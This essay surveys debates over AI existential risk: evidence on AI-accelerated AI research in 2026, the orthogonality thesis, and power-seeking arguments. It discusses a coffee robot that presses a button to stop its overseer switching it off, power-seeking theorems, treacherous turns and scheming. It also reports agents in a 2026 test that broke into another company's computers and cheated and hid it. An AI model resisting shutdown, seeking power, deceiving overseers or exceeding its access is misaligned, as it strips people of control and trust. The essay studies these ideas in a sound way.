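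Chollet argues convincingly that an isolated machine could not become all-powerful by thinking alone. But the machines that now do AI research work inside companies, with the papers, code and computers that human researchers have, and alongside many copies of themselves. A weaker version of his argument still has some force, because intelligence alone can't determine how an experiment will turn out, and machines have to wait for the results as people do.

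### One project or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is an unusual skeptic because he expects economic growth to speed up enormously. He estimates that the world economy took about a thousand years to double under farming and about fifteen under industry, and that after the next such change it might double in months or even weeks. In a 2008 debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that a single project could improve its machine so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements that spread from firm to firm, so a project that tried to invent all of them alone would fall behind those that traded and copied.

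In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky examines how much more intelligent a mind can become by using its intelligence to improve itself. His main evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, yet only humans have built cities and rockets, so he infers that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, and that this happened across a whole species. They argued again in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all earlier Go programs without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw it as an example of one simple method replacing a great deal of accumulated knowledge, while Hanson saw it as one success in a narrow game.

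So far AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Language models learned from the writing of millions of people, and several companies with broadly similar methods have stayed close to one another. That pattern may be less clear inside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies keep models more powerful than the ones they sell. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) A sudden local jump would have to start with one of these unreleased models, and outsiders wouldn't see it.

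### AI research by AI in 2026

Measuring *b* would require improving the machines that do the research, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much faster their successors improved. Nobody has run that experiment. The figures from 2026 come from companies that were adding staff, computers and better models at once.

OpenAI published the most detailed estimates in November. *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks from OpenAI's researchers without help.

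- For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.
- For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.
- By type of work, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the working time of agents per researcher rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per day. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as OpenAI warns. The figures also don't measure how much this labor adds to the next model. OpenAI puts frontier progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on a capabilities index, 17 percent above an outside estimate of 14 that goes back to late 2024.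 Those two numbers cover different periods, and research takes months to reach a finished model, so the gap between the rise in labor and the rise in progress may shrink. For now, it is the sort of gap that Thorstad would expect. Staff still credited people with most of the central ideas in the two latest models, though one researcher said that an agent had supplied important ones.

Machines are worse at choosing what to try than at carrying it out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags far behind them in choosing goals. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers also thought they were better than agents at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one was not at all sure this would last.

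Agents have also done badly at open-ended research from start to finish, as in Epoch's test of whether models could match a new human training method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had produced the work. These tests show that part of the loop was still missing in 2026, but they can't measure *b*, the strength of the feedback once machines supply that part.

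The best evidence for premise 2 comes from inside Anthropic. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). They saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though they changed their minds about this several times as more data came in. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up.

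That share is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computers for them. When he counts these extra computers, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, the doubling at Anthropic is a poor guide to an explosion on fixed hardware, because much of the doubling came from added hardware.

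Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits many recent gains to better algorithms and not just to more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. This answers the objection that AI improves only as fast as companies can enlarge their training runs. McCandlish adds that progress may speed up further as AI takes on more of the research on algorithms. But his disclosure is about past gains, and he still calls computing an important foundation of AI research. Better data may also explain some of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025.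 Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds at full size, a machine would need a supply of better data as well as good ideas to improve itself.

OpenAI's view of its own progress falls between the two camps. Its internal measure of how well its models predict text improved much faster in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and computing, and only partly to automation. Yet its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances as early as 2027. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shares his company's curve for the same kind of measure. He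 points out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it doesn't capture everything research adds to a model.

AI now speeds up AI research to some degree, so premise 2 is hard to dismiss as fantasy. Whether *b* is above or below 1 remains unknown.

### If the premise is false

If Thorstad is right and *b* is one half, Bostrom's version of the danger is badly weakened, because his singleton would be much less likely to form. Hanson's objection weakens it to a similar degree even if *b* is high, because many machines would then improve rapidly together.

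Slow improvement would weaken Russell's version much less, because a fixed and slightly wrong objective does harm however slowly the machine became competent. In the table above, even the slowing curve reaches 26 times the starting level within ten years. If the starting level is roughly human and the scale is meaningful, that is far beyond human ability. The gradual loss of control he describes doesn't require a sudden jump either, and slow progress might make each step easier to accept.

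A slower rise would give people more time to respond, which would make premises 5 and 6 less likely to hold. How much the extra time helps depends on whether methods of control improve as fast as the machines do. Pachocki doubts that these methods would keep up with the full acceleration he thinks possible, even with AI helping on both sides. They would be much more likely to keep up if *b* were low, provided that somebody was working on them.

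## Whether a very intelligent machine would have good goals

How fast machines improve would matter much less if they reliably ended up with good goals. Premise 3 is that they would not, because high ability does not bring good goals and good goals are hard to specify. Many skeptics find the first reason hard to believe, and can't imagine that a mind capable of running the world would devote itself to making paperclips.

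### Possible, likely and lasting

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". People who argue about it usually mean one of three claims.

- *Possible*: a superintelligent machine with a terrible final goal could exist.
- *Likely*: if people build a superintelligence by the methods they actually use, it will probably have a bad final goal.
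- *Lasting*: a machine that starts with a bad final goal will keep it as it becomes more able.

The thesis, as worded, is only that such a machine is possible, and Bostrom confirms this in a footnote, where he calls the combinations "logically possible". A car that swerves left whenever the driver brakes is also possible, but it endangers nobody because no factory makes one. The case for danger also requires that the bad goal be reasonably likely and last long enough to do the damage.

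*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people switch between these claims. They defend the mere possibility of hostile AI, which is easy, and then go on as if they had shown it to be likely. This criticism is fair to a lot of popular writing but less fair to Bostrom, who argues separately for each of the other claims. He thinks bad goals are likely because a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He thinks goals tend to last because a machine that let someone change its final goal would do less to achieve its current one. He allows exceptions, such as a machine whose final goal is to become compassionate, or one that drops part of its goal because that part is too unlikely to matter to justify the resources needed to store it.

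Engineers would have to get a machine's goals right only once if those goals lasted. If the goals drifted, they could get worse as well as better. So a skeptic who expects a machine to outgrow bad goals needs a reason to think they would drift toward good ones.

### Feelings, morality and reason

In a 2016 article for Slate, the science writer Michael Chorost argued that a superintelligence would cover the Earth with solar panels only if it wanted to, and that wanting requires feelings, which no software has. If a machine did want something, he argued, people would punish it for behaving badly, and to survive it would have to develop "a human-like moral sense" (quoted in Conn, 2016, *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*). In his view, by the time it could make plans for the whole planet, it would know that covering the planet with panels was wrong. Michael Shermer (2017) likewise argues that a computer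 would need emotions to "want" to make the world into paperclips.

In her reply for the Future of Life Institute, Ariel Conn answers that programs pursue goals without any feelings. A robot programmed to treat reaching its destination as more important than keeping to its path will go around an obstacle, and the argument for danger requires only this kind of goal. She also doubts that punishment would teach a machine morality, because every child knows that one way to avoid trouble is not to get caught. Moreover, punishment works only while people are strong enough to punish. If premise 6 is true and a superintelligence could overpower humanity, fear of punishment would not restrain it.

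Chorost also described how machines might come to have feelings. Engineers would put robots in a dangerous environment that destroys the ineffective ones, and let the survivors pass on their strategies. The first moral intuitions would be simple, such as "energy is good, no energy is bad", and the robots might later learn to return favors and avoid harming their kin. SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) agrees with Chorost that a machine without wants would not try to take over, but finds this proposal alarming, because evolution also produced sharks that eat their siblings in the womb. Even if everything went as Chorost hoped, the robots' kin would be other robots, not humans.

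He also drew hope from history, because people have become less violent as they have learned to reason and trade with one another, and he expected machines to do the same. Conn asks how humanity would survive the machines' violent early period.

Philosophers have long disputed whether beliefs alone can move anyone to act. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that they can't. A person who learns that a glass contains poison will put it down only if he wants to live. On his view, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on making paperclips. Immanuel Kant and his followers hold that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong thereby has a motive not to do it. Because philosophers still disagree about this, Russell goes too far when he writes that Hume refuted the idea that sufficient intelligence produces the right goals.

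Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some beliefs can, a machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them. It might be a superb planner and never acquire those beliefs, or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Each of these would leave a very intelligent machine with terrible goals possible without making it likely. If Kant is right, such a machine would have to either lack certain moral beliefs or have a desire that overrides them, and engineers might seldom build one like that.

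### Understanding the trouble it causes

Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks listing AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among things that won't happen. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks says that a malevolent machine would need to intend to act and to understand human goals and motives, and that deep learning does not give a machine intent. Russell, who regards Brooks as the most explicit critic of the orthogonality thesis, quotes him denying that a program could be clever enough to subvert society to achieve a goal people gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them.

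Russell replies that the program may well understand. If the best plan for reaching its goal hurts people, they must have left something they value out of the goal. The program can know about the damage in detail and still give it no weight when choosing a plan. Human criminals show that this is possible, since a skilled fraudster understands very well what it means for a pensioner to lose her savings and uses that understanding to take them.

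His reply assumes the standard model. Under that assumption Brooks is wrong, since understanding alone doesn't change a fixed objective. Russell points out that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it gets better at driving. But Brooks has a stronger case if people give the machine an instruction in ordinary words and it tries to do what they mean. A machine that responded to "make the sponsor happy" by implanting electrodes would then have misunderstood the instruction, and it would be odd for a machine that understands people so badly to be brilliant at deceiving them. The orthogonality thesis can't settle which kind of machine people are building, since that is an engineering question.

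In the 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell gave no argument for her belief that a superintelligence would care about human values. Mitchell (2019) suggests one by calling the superintelligence of these debates "strangely mechanical". She also says there that until people understand intelligence much better, speculation about aligning it will remain science fiction and a poor basis for policy. This lack of understanding is equal reason to distrust confident forecasts of machines with alien goals and her own forecast, since someone who can't yet say what intelligence is can't be sure that it comes with concern for people.

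### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) turn the suspicion that something is odd about the imagined machine into a precise objection. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* reduces the standard case to three lines.

The argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

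Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think A and B are both true, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In A it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In B it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. If they are right, C doesn't follow. They then try each meaning in both A and B.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | A: AI could escape human control | B: any goal is possible |
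|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful, because such a mind can reconsider its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because such a machine stays inside its task | True |

The doubt about B is based on how people behave. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. Someone brought up to make paperclips could come to see that there are better things to do. The doubt about A is based on game-playing programs, which are already far better than people at their games and have never threatened anyone. A chess program has no information beyond the 64 squares. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world, as people do.

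Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. The standard case works only if this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never thinks "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They see no reason why its thinking should stop short of that.

The paperclip machine is a good test of this argument. Suppose its intelligence is fully general, so it can think about anything. It reads all of moral philosophy, concludes that turning people into paperclips is monstrous, and considers giving up paperclips for a worthier goal. But it makes every decision by counting the paperclips in each possible future, and there would be fewer if it changed its goal, so it keeps the goal it has. The machine has reflected thoroughly, and "intelligence" has the same meaning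 in A and B. If such a machine could exist, C follows after all.

Müller and Cannon anticipate a repair of this kind and call it moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that its defenders would have to show both that this combination is possible and that a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. The second demand doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, which is highly motivated, though not by morality. They also consider relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, as an explanation for why a machine wouldn't revise its goals. Relativism isn't needed either, because the machine could judge its goal to be far worse than the alternatives and pursue it anyway.

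After the paper appeared, its authors invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in an exchange titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* They said that, as they read the orthogonality thesis, a machine cannot consider whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. A critic answered that agents can consider whatever they like, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved". This objection is central because the thesis doesn't limit what a machine can think about.

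Another critic tried to show what single-mindedness might be like from the inside by imagining a woman in a simulated world whose other inhabitants feel nothing. She knows that all real people, including her children, will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. She would bribe the other player, seize whatever power helped, and see no point in winning honorably. She has full general intelligence, yet she would reject most of the thoughts that are supposed to change the program's mind. Someone else in the exchange imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Each might still prefer his own country, because that preference came from his history and not from reasoning.

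The authors had intended claim A to mean that a superintelligence would definitely escape control, but they conceded that the argument might not need a claim that strong. They also admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and stressed that they were criticizing one argument for existential risk, not denying that the risk exists.

Their objection still has some force against the claim that bad goals last. The paperclip machine keeps its goal because its inventor defined it as judging everything by paperclips. People don't seem to work that way, and a machine with a more human mind might not either. Some of the critics replied that people only revise their instrumental goals. In their view, a man who gives up chocolate when he learns how much fat it contains wanted to be thin all along. But this reply is very hard to test, because one can describe any change of goal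 as the discovery of a deeper one.

Even if machines do revise their final goals, they could settle on dangerous ones. Müller and Cannon assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. A critic pointed out that this alone would not make the machines safe, since they might all come to see people as evil beings who had enslaved them. Müller and Cannon say that the case for human extinction as the ethically best outcome "has some arguments speaking in its favour", though they don't advocate it. A machine that thought sincerely about ethics could therefore still be an existential risk.

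### Values learned from human writing

Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones seemed well founded in 2012, when a programmer who wanted a machine to respect human values would have had to define them. Developers of language models don't have to write such definitions, because the models learn much of their behavior in training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict how a quarrel, a court judgment or a letter of apology continues, the model has to learn what people admire, resent and forgive. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Someone who asks such a model how to make a rich sponsor happy will get suggestions about friends, health and worthwhile work. It would take extra effort to produce a model whose only goal was to make paperclips.

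This is probably the best objection to premise 3 since *Superintelligence*. In the LessWrong exchange *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a critic of Müller and Cannon allowed that engineers could point a machine at human morality and have it copy what it found. He thought this was far from the default, because they could just as well point it at any other part of the universe. But training on human writing makes people the default target. The difficulty of specifying good goals, which Russell emphasized, now lies less in writing them down than in getting a machine to act on values it already understands.

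Getting a machine to act on human values is a separate problem from teaching it what they are, though. Bostrom's machine with the electrodes also understood what its engineers meant by "happy". Good test results don't settle the matter either, since a model may only have learned which answers earn high ratings. Ordinary language models can explain why it is wrong to break into another company's computers, yet OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test in 2026. Some of them had tasks they could not complete without cheating, and they cheated and tried to hide it. More knowledge of human values would probably not have prevented this. The test measured what the agents were capable of, so it is poor evidence of how such systems usually behave, and in everyday use they mostly do what decent people would want. But mostly good behavior is much less reassuring in a machine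 that could do irreversible harm when it behaves badly.

Human writing is also a mixed source of goals. One participant in the exchange defended the orthogonality thesis with a list of goals people have held, including Hitler's plan to kill everyone he considered inferior and Andrew Wiles's wish to prove Fermat's last theorem. A machine that copied people accurately could end up with any of these goals. Very few people have wanted everyone dead, so a machine that learns from people is less likely to have extinction as a final goal, but wanting to rule over others is much more common.

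### How close is close enough

Training will never reproduce human values exactly, and some versions of the argument treat any error as fatal. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts disputes that any error would be fatal in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). People disagree with one another, and would probably still disagree after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If a machine's goals fell within that region, the result would be about as good, on average, as a future shaped by some other person's values. Grace writes *d* for the distance between a machine's goals and the human-like goals its makers tried to give it. Safety only requires *d* to be below some limit, but nobody knows either *d* or the limit.

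She suspects that *d* could be very small, because AI systems learn other complicated things well. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a machine's goals included everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, its ideal future might be one wonderful moment repeated forever. Grace answers that one could call human faces fragile too, because a face without a nose looks very wrong. Yet systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person listing human values from memory might leave out the dislike of boredom, but learning from data rarely produces that kind of mistake.

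She adds that she can't describe a goal that is only slightly different from human values and yet catastrophic. An invented example suggests what one might look like. Suppose people value a future at joy × variety, and a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between the two. The best division is 50 and 50, which is worth 2,500. A machine slightly biased toward joy might choose 55 for joy and 45 for variety, which is worth 2,475. The loss is only 1 percent, so Grace's optimism is right for this machine.

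Suppose another machine has learned to add joy and variety instead of multiplying them, again with slightly more weight on joy. In everyday examples, where people have a fair amount of both, adding and multiplying rank most futures in the same order, so training might not reveal the mistake. But if the machine were free to choose any division of the 100 units, it would put them all into joy and none into variety, and the true value of that future is 100 × 0, or 0.

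Which of these machines is the better model depends on how far a real system would push its goal and how well its values would carry over to choices its training didn't cover. The comparison with faces helps less here, because a face generator mostly has to produce faces like the ones it was trained on, while a superintelligence would have options that nobody had ever recorded or rated.

Grace names one problem that could make *d* very large no matter how much data the developers use. Training might accidentally produce a system that is waiting to make the treacherous turn Bostrom described, and its real goals could be almost anything.

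## Whether a machine would seek power or resist being stopped

A machine would need a motive to wait for the right moment to turn on people. According to Premise 4, most goals, even harmless-looking ones, provide that motive because they give a machine reason to keep running and gain resources. Many skeptics reply that machines have no urge to survive or gain resources because they never evolved.

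### Drives that nobody built in

Steven Pinker argued in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that reasoning in people comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. A machine designed by engineers has no such history, and could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in an old American comic strip who barbecue themselves for people to eat. In a remark that Skeptic reprints, Pinker says that people who fear a robot takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

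Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't make it want to. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live mostly alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. In both species the males do the fighting, over mates, so Zador and LeCun think dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

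They are probably right that a machine would not value power or survival for its own sake unless the way it was made gave it that value. But Bostrom never said otherwise. Premise 4 is about instrumental goals, such as getting electricity in order to make paperclips, and the behavior of elephants has little bearing on whether electricity is useful for that.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* addresses the instrumental version of the argument. It objects that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. This may well be true, but the worry is about systems that are not properly designed.

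The evolutionary argument is also weaker than it once was, because a language model could learn something like these drives from the human writing it imitates.

### The coffee robot

When LeCun shared his article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange, one of the few times leading figures on both sides have argued directly about premise 4.

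Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Its small world also contains a person who might switch it off and a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the person has a 1 percent chance of interfering. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. The best plan for getting the coffee therefore includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

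LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards. He pointed out that the robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He said its designers would build safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more, much as societies pass new laws when people find new ways to misbehave. If all that failed, he argued, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second one specialized in stopping it.

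A penalty for harm works as a safeguard in the coffee example. If the robot loses 0.02 points for harming the person, it has no reason to press the button for a gain of 0.01. But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. If the robot has a million cups to deliver instead of one, the same 1 percent risk means an average loss of 10,000 points, so a penalty of 0.02 makes no difference. Designers could choose an enormous penalty, but it would cover only the kinds of harm they had thought of. Many jobs that companies would like to hand over, such as running a power grid, also have no end point like the delivery of the coffee.

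Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan. A robot would risk retaliation unless it were all-powerful, in which case it could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's point is a good objection to stories of killer robots, but not to the risk of disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone's death.

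LeCun compared a superintelligence without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. Russell replied by citing LeCun's own account of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. To Russell, this showed that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of users and had found out only afterwards. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. By the end they agreed that people can't foresee every effect of an objective and must be able to change it, but they still disagreed about how likely somebody is to build a dangerously powerful system whose objective people can't change in time.

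Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem but Russell was not, given what was at stake. They disagreed about acceptable risk as much as about machines.

LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for one that was, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". This was a fair description then, but the agents of 2026 have made it outdated.

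### Three times in four

Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that everyone in the exchange had missed the real question, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given what one believes about the machine's objective. His own attempt to answer it is the best-known mathematical argument for premise 4.

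In a toy example, a machine has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to an off state that it can never leave, and the right door leads to three rooms, any of which it can settle in. The machine's objective is unknown, so each of the four outcomes gets a random reward, drawn in the same way. Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of being the most rewarding. Since three of the four are behind the right door, there is a three-in-four chance that going right is the best plan. With 99 rooms, the chance would be 99 in 100.

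*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result that doesn't need random draws. Any four rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be shuffled among the four outcomes in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of these shuffles, and in the other 18 the machine does best to stay on. The general result covers cases where one choice leads to a part of the world that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers. Under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favor the choice with more options as favor the other, whatever the original rewards were.

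The result applies to many situations in which someone could switch a machine off, because being switched off usually leads to a single state that never changes. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of states within reach. A machine that maximizes only its long-run average reward will tend to avoid the ghosts, even if its rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

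"Power" here is a technical term for the reward a machine could secure from a given position if it acted perfectly, averaged over the objectives it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position with no choices has a power of ½, and a position from which the machine can settle in either of two states has a power of ⅔. Seeking power in this sense is often harmless. For example, the same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it would rule out every future in which the vase is whole.

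Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are far from a forecast. Their theorems cover machines that act perfectly in a finite world they can observe completely, whereas real systems make mistakes and see only part of their world. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but haven't proved it. They only conjecture that such machines would accumulate resources at other people's expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, takes power from others. They also admit that counting every shuffle of the rewards equally ignores designers' efforts to choose good ones.

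### From keeping options open to taking over

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He proves that if Sia faces a single decision between two acts, her desires are as likely to favor one as the other, however useful one of them may look to people.

Over a series of decisions, though, Gallow finds a bias like Turner's. Suppose Sia can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize has the same chance of being her favorite, so she will take the first only one time in ten and will otherwise wait. Gallow concludes that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later and acts whose results are easier to predict.

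His remaining bias is toward keeping her desires, which is on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that makes her certain to choose *a*. Keeping them allows two possible outcomes, and changing them allows only one. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favorite by her present desires, keeping them is better two times in three.

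Gallow finds no general bias toward the rest of the list: survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. A game of Russian roulette shows how survival can conflict with having more choices. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills her one time in six and otherwise brings her back to the same choice. If all else is equal, a preference for having choices later leads her to pull the trigger. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

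Even the bias he grants would matter a good deal, since a machine that protects its desires has a reason to stop people from correcting them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute this bias too, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so there may be no moment when the agent fails to serve a goal it has. But a machine that plans ahead, like the paperclip maker, judges its plans by the goal it has now. Predicting its behavior requires knowing how it ranks those plans, whether or not a different ranking would be irrational.

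Sia is also strange because her desires are random, so she is as likely to care about which button she presses as about anything the button does. Gallow says that training a machine for a task probably makes it want to do that task, but he sets this aside for the sake of the argument. A machine that wants to do its task seems much more like Russell's robot than like Sia, and it has a use for electricity whatever the result of the shuffles.

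David Thorstad also attacks premise 2. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. He says the case for catastrophe needs that last, much stronger claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors.

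Thorstad then uses the same counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the other door still leads to three rooms, then ten of the thirteen outcomes are in Dreamland, and a machine with random rewards will go there about 77 percent of the time. So engineers could make most machines harmless by adding more states to Dreamland. If one objects that a clever machine would see that ten ways of counting sheep are no better than one, then the number of outcomes isn't what matters, and the theorem is no longer a reason to expect machines to avoid the off state.

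This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on counting alone, but Russell's is not one of them. A robot that wants to deliver coffee will find none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, so it will avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids being switched off.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but he doesn't think he was ever close to becoming one, because he learned his values rather than getting them from a random draw. In an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the machine. He says they show at most that designers should use some judgment.

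His criticism is strong against the idea that nearly any superintelligence would seize the world. But he asks the other side to show that a wide range of agents would do so, when fewer would still be dangerous. Very few people have ever tried to conquer a continent, and those who did caused enormous harm. If only some machines would try to seize the world, premise 4 alone can't make catastrophe the default, and the risk depends on how often training produces a machine with bad enough goals.

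Thorstad thinks a machine would be this dangerous only if its values were very badly wrong. One that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm, like the robot with a million cups to deliver. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of morality would go so wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everybody tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

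### What training selects

The theorems are one example of a counting argument, which has the form "there are many more Xs than Ys, so we will probably get an X". The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute this inference in general. They focus on Joe Carlsmith's argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals until it can escape. Far more goals would lead a machine to scheme than would make it honestly helpful, so it may seem that training will usually produce a schemer.

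Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers had trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million problems in four-digit addition. The ways of getting those 992 right and nearly all the others wrong outnumber the ways of learning to add by a factor too large to compute with ordinary software. By the counting argument, the network should almost certainly have memorized its examples and learned nothing more, but networks trained like this do learn to add.

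Other researchers have deliberately produced bad networks, which were nearly perfect on their training examples but did little better than a coin toss on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task passed close to many such networks but reached one that was right on 98.5 percent of new examples. Training is therefore much more likely to produce some networks than others, and the number of possible bad networks is a poor guide to how often it will produce one.

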